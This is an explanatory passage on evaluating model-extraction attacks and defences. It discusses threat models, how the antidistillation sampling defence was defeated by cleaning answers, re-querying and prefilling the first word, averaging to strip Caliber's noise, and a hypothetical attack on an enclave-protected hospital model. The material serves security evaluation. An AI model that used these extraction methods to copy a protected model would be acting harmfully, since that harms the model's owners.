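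Attacks also improve, and newer ones sometimes need only a small fraction of the queries that earlier ones did. This is a reason to plan for a stronger attacker than any seen so far.

Other researchers object that the assumed attackers have become unrealistic. Giovanni Apruzzese and others made this objection in the title of a 2023 paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". Computing gradients normally requires a model's weights. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Kathrin Grosse and others in which most deployed models accepted no outside queries and some accepted fewer than 100 or 1,000, though unlimited queries were the second most common answer. An owner who prepares for millions of queries that nobody can send may get slower software or worse answers, and may neglect a supplier's weak passwords.

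Kerckhoffs's principle covers only the attacker's knowledge of the design, so it doesn't settle this dispute. It doesn't imply that the attacker has the key, a licensed copy or a million queries. Someone can accept the principle and still object to an experiment in which the attacker reads what is inside the enclave.

Whether an experiment should use a strong attacker depends on what it is meant to prove. Suppose attacker B can do everything attacker A can, and more. If B cannot succeed, neither can A, and if A can succeed, so can B. The reverse does not follow in either case, because B may succeed where A cannot.

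| | The attack succeeded | The attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment's attacker could do more than the real one | The real attacker may lack whatever made it work | Reassuring, if the attack was competent |
| The experiment's attacker could do less than the real one | The real attacker can do it too | Little reassurance |

Oliynyk and colleagues similarly consider attacks that work with little knowledge a greater threat, and attacks that assume a lot of knowledge more useful for testing defences.

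An experiment's attacker can be compared with a real one only when one of them has everything the other has. A customer with a licensed copy and a dishonest employee of the vendor have different kinds of access, so a defence that stops the customer may do nothing against the employee. An experiment also tests only some of the attacks its attacker could try. In the SOLID experiments, for example, the attacker had excellent access to the locked layers' output but started the replacement layers from random numbers.

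### A defence that beat a passive attacker

Antidistillation sampling, a defence that Savani and others published in 2025, looked effective mainly because its first test used a passive attacker. The defence changes a model's token probabilities to favour tokens expected to harm a surrogate model trained on its output. It cut the surrogate's accuracy by about 40% but also lowered the protected model's own accuracy by 20%. The attacker in that test put each of 5,231 school mathematics problems to the model once and trained on the raw answers.

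Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, kept the same problems, models and training method but let the attacker do more. The protected answers often contained repeated passages. Deleting them recovered much of the lost accuracy and required no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence.

The researchers then let the attacker ask again when an answer was wrong. At the three mildest of five settings, twice as many queries as problems were enough for the surrogate to do almost as well as one trained on unprotected answers. Finally, they let the attacker choose the first word of each answer, as some APIs do. Starting every answer with "First" added about five percentage points, and with enough queries the surrogate recovered nearly all the lost accuracy at all five settings.

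Asking the model again helps only an attacker who can tell which answers are wrong. An attacker can check answers to school mathematics problems, which come with solutions, or to a hospital's old notes, which its staff have already coded. This would be harder for an attacker who wanted good answers to open questions.

### Checks on the attacker's means

An evaluator should check access first, because a mismatch there can make the other checks unnecessary. DeepSeek's API lets users choose how an answer begins, but Anthropic removed that option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The attack that begins the answer with "First" is therefore realistic against DeepSeek's API and impossible against those Claude models. Libon and colleagues advise repeating the evaluation whenever the interface changes.

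The labels papers use for an attacker's prior knowledge can mislead. Oliynyk and colleagues found that some authors call an attack "data-free" only if it uses no real data at any stage, while others use the term if the surrogate is trained without real data. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) tested 180 kinds of attack on each of three image classifiers. Its data-free attacker used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to make pictures resembling the target's subject matter. The attacker had no photographs but benefited from what the generator had learned from other people's photographs.

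With 45,000 queries against one of the classifiers, a surrogate trained on the generated pictures reached 78.78% fidelity. Using similar photographs raised this to 87.83%, and using pictures from the target's own collection raised it to 91.71%. An evaluator who doesn't check what data the attacker had may wrongly believe that the attacker started with no data, or may worry about an attack that works only for someone who already has the owner's data.

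The query budget in a paper may reflect only the size of a convenient dataset. Libon and colleagues suggest a fairer budget based on how many times honest users must ask to get a correct answer, since the defence spoils some of their answers too. If the protected model is right 70% of the time, a correct answer takes at least 1/0.7, or about 1.4, attempts on average. An attacker with 5,231 problems should then get at least 7,473 queries. This check exposes defences that held only because the experiment stopped early, and attacks that need more queries than anyone could send.

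A poor starting model can also make a defence look strong. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a surrogate that began from random weights reached about 50% fidelity after 1,000 queries. One that began from a public model reached 81% against the same target. The two had different architectures, so the starting weights don't explain the whole difference. Still, when an experiment starts its surrogate from random weights, an evaluator should ask which public model a real attacker would have used instead.

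### Checks on what the result means

An experiment on a partly open model needs at least two baselines: the best model the attacker could build without the target, and the black-box reference. Both should get as much tuning as the main attack, or the attack will look better than it is.

The starting model's score also matters, because a thief can always keep that model. *Caliber* (2026) describes a defence that adds noise to the scores an API returns. Without this defence, three small language models gained 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 points by training on the target's output. At a stronger setting of the defence, two of the three ended 0.4 and 1.3 points below their starting scores. A thief would discard those two surrogates and keep the starting models, so the defence reduced the gain to zero in both cases. Counting the negative figures as extra protection would overstate its effect.

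The evaluator should then ask whether anyone designed an attack with the protection in mind. Someone who knows that *Caliber* adds noise can ask the same question M times and average the answers. If the noise is independent each time, averaging shrinks it by a factor of √M, so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many queries. If repeating the identical question doesn't help, the attacker has to write near-duplicates, which takes still more effort.

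That is a serious obstacle for an attacker who pays by the query. But a machine like the hospital's answers five queries a second without charge, so an attacker could ask it 50,000 questions 100 times each in less than 12 days.

Published defences often lack such a test. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, surveyed more than 100 papers on attacks and defences and warned that many defences can be fooled or work only under specific conditions. A protection that stops older attacks, as ArrowCloak stopped ArrowMatch, will face harder ones from future attackers.

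The metric has to match what the real attacker wants. One surrogate in *Attackers Can Do Better* had a fidelity of 93.50%. It agreed with the target on 98.44% of the pictures the target classified correctly, but on only 21.13% of those the target got wrong. This surrogate would serve a rival well, but an attacker who wants to study the target's mistakes would learn little from it.

A real attacker also has to judge the surrogate without the researchers' test set. With 1,000 queries, an attacker who had only generated pictures would have measured 93.18% accuracy for a surrogate that scored 66.20% on that test set, and might sell a bad copy as a result. Another attacker, whose photographs were harder than the target's, would have measured 61.22% for a surrogate that scored 68.60%, and might give up on a fairly good copy.

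Finally, the evaluator compares the total cost with the attacker's alternatives. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that query fees leave out the cost of training the surrogate and finding a suitable architecture, and Libon and colleagues would set the budget by the attacker's next-best option, such as training a comparable model. If theft and honest work lead to an equally good product, theft pays when

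C_access + C_queries + C_training + p × L < C_honest

where the first three terms are the costs of getting access, collecting answers and training the surrogate, p is the chance of being caught, and L is the loss if that happens. C_honest is the cost of building the product without stealing. The comparison keeps an evaluator from treating an attack as a threat when its cost would deter any real thief.

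### Testing attacks and defences together

Several researchers want shared tests to include these questions. In a June 2026 position paper, Kurmanji, Au, Shen and Lane argued for evaluating attacks and defences together, under the limits that real APIs impose. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, the proposal would separate four things that experiments tend to mix up: how the attacker chooses queries, how much a surrogate learns from a fixed set of answers, whether the provider notices, and what the provider does about it. The paper did not include a working benchmark.

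The October benchmark by Liu and colleagues applies part of the idea. In one test, the attacker tried to remove a hidden signal from protected answers by translating them into French and back. This weakened the signal but also lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 58.05% to 48.62%, a loss that would not have shown up if the test had measured only the signal.

Libon and colleagues want defence papers to report results for several attackers, each described by a query budget, a number of distinct questions and what the interface allows. They say these three things fully specify a threat model, but for a partly open model they leave out which layers the attacker holds and which public models resemble the target. They also treat all computing on the attacker's own machines as free, which is prudent when testing a defence but doesn't help in deciding whether theft would be profitable. Both proposals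 deal with APIs, so the owner of a partly open model would have to add the missing items.

### A submitted experiment on the hospital model

Suppose the vendor hires a security firm to attack the hospital model, whose first two layers run in an enclave on the hospital's server. The figures in this example are invented. The firm's attacker has administrator rights on the server, knows the public base model and sends 50,000 clinical notes of 500 tokens each. For every token, the attacker records the vector of 4,096 numbers that leaves the enclave. At two bytes per number, the recordings take up about 205 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

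The attacker then puts the public base's first two layers in place of the locked ones and trains them to reproduce the recorded vectors. The firm reports these scores on a clinical coding test with 10,000 questions:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Best model the attacker could build without the vendor's | 60 |
| Public base trained on 50,000 of the vendor model's text answers | 62 |
| Released layers with the base's first two layers, no queries | 64 |
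| The same model after training on the vectors, average of five runs | 68 |
| Vendor's model | 70 |

The attack closed 80% of the gap, compared with 20% for an attacker who used only text answers. The five runs scored 66.4, 67.5, 68.1, 68.6 and 69.4, so four of them reached the 67 points that count as success. Chance typically moves a score by only half a point on a test this size. Under the threat model, the protection counts as broken if an attack has even a one-in-ten chance of success, so locking two layers is not enough against an attacker with this access.

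The vendor compares the firm's attacker with three people or organisations it might face. The employee is a hospital clerk who uses the software to assign billing codes.

| Check | Curious employee | Competitor | State service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Codes on a screen | Full control of a licensed server | The same, and possibly the vendor's own systems |
| Prior knowledge | Clinical notes | Clinical notes, architecture, public base | The same or more |
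| Query budget | About 50,000 notes a year | 158 million notes a year | At least as many |
| Starting model | Any public model | The exact public base | The exact public base |
| Baseline that matters | 62, from text answers | 62, from text answers | 70, from the original files |
| Adapting the attack | Unlikely | Yes, with its own engineers | Yes, with specialists |
| Measure of success | A usable copy | 67 on clinical coding | Depends on the mission |
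| Alternative to the attack | Doing without | Paying for labelled notes | Stealing the files |

The clerk handles 200 notes a day, or 50,000 in a working year of 250 days. That matches the experiment's query count, but the score of 68 doesn't apply because the clerk never sees a vector. The relevant result is the 62, from an attacker who saw the model's full text answers. That attacker had more information than the clerk and still fell five points short, which is reassuring if the firm trained that surrogate properly.

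The hospital's server administrator, by contrast, already has the access that the experiment assumed and would need only a copy of the firm's code or the skill to carry out the attack.

The competitor passes every check. It can send 50,000 notes in under three hours and has engineers who could improve on the firm's method. Say the licence, engineers and computing cost $150,000 in total. The competitor could instead pay specialists $40 a note to code 20,000 notes, for $800,000, and let us assume this would also bring its own model to 67. If a lawsuit would cost it $5 million, theft pays when

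150,000 + p × 5,000,000 < 800,000

which means when the chance of being caught is below 13%. The vendor would be unwise to count on recognising a copy on the market more than one time in eight, so it should plan for this attack.

A state service could run the same attack, but the experiment has little bearing on whether the service would get the model, because it might be able to take the original files from the vendor and get all 70 points. If the vendor brought such a service back into scope, the vendor should spend the money on securing its own servers first.

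If the experiment had failed even with full control of the server, the vendor would have had good evidence that the clerk, who has much less control, would fail too. It would have had only weak evidence that the competitor would fail, because 50,000 notes are about 0.03% of what the competitor's licensed copy can process in a year. It would have learned nothing about a state service that can take the files.

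The firm's table also helps the vendor choose a remedy. The attacker got 64 points without any queries by using the base's first layers, so the vendor could retrain the locked layers until they no longer resemble the base's. That should lower the 64 but might not lower the 68, since the vectors would still reveal what the retrained layers do. A cap on queries wouldn't help, because any cap high enough for the hospital's normal work would also allow 50,000 queries. If retraining fails when the firm repeats its attack, the vendor will have to run the whole model in protected hardware or stop licensing it to customers it doesn't trust.
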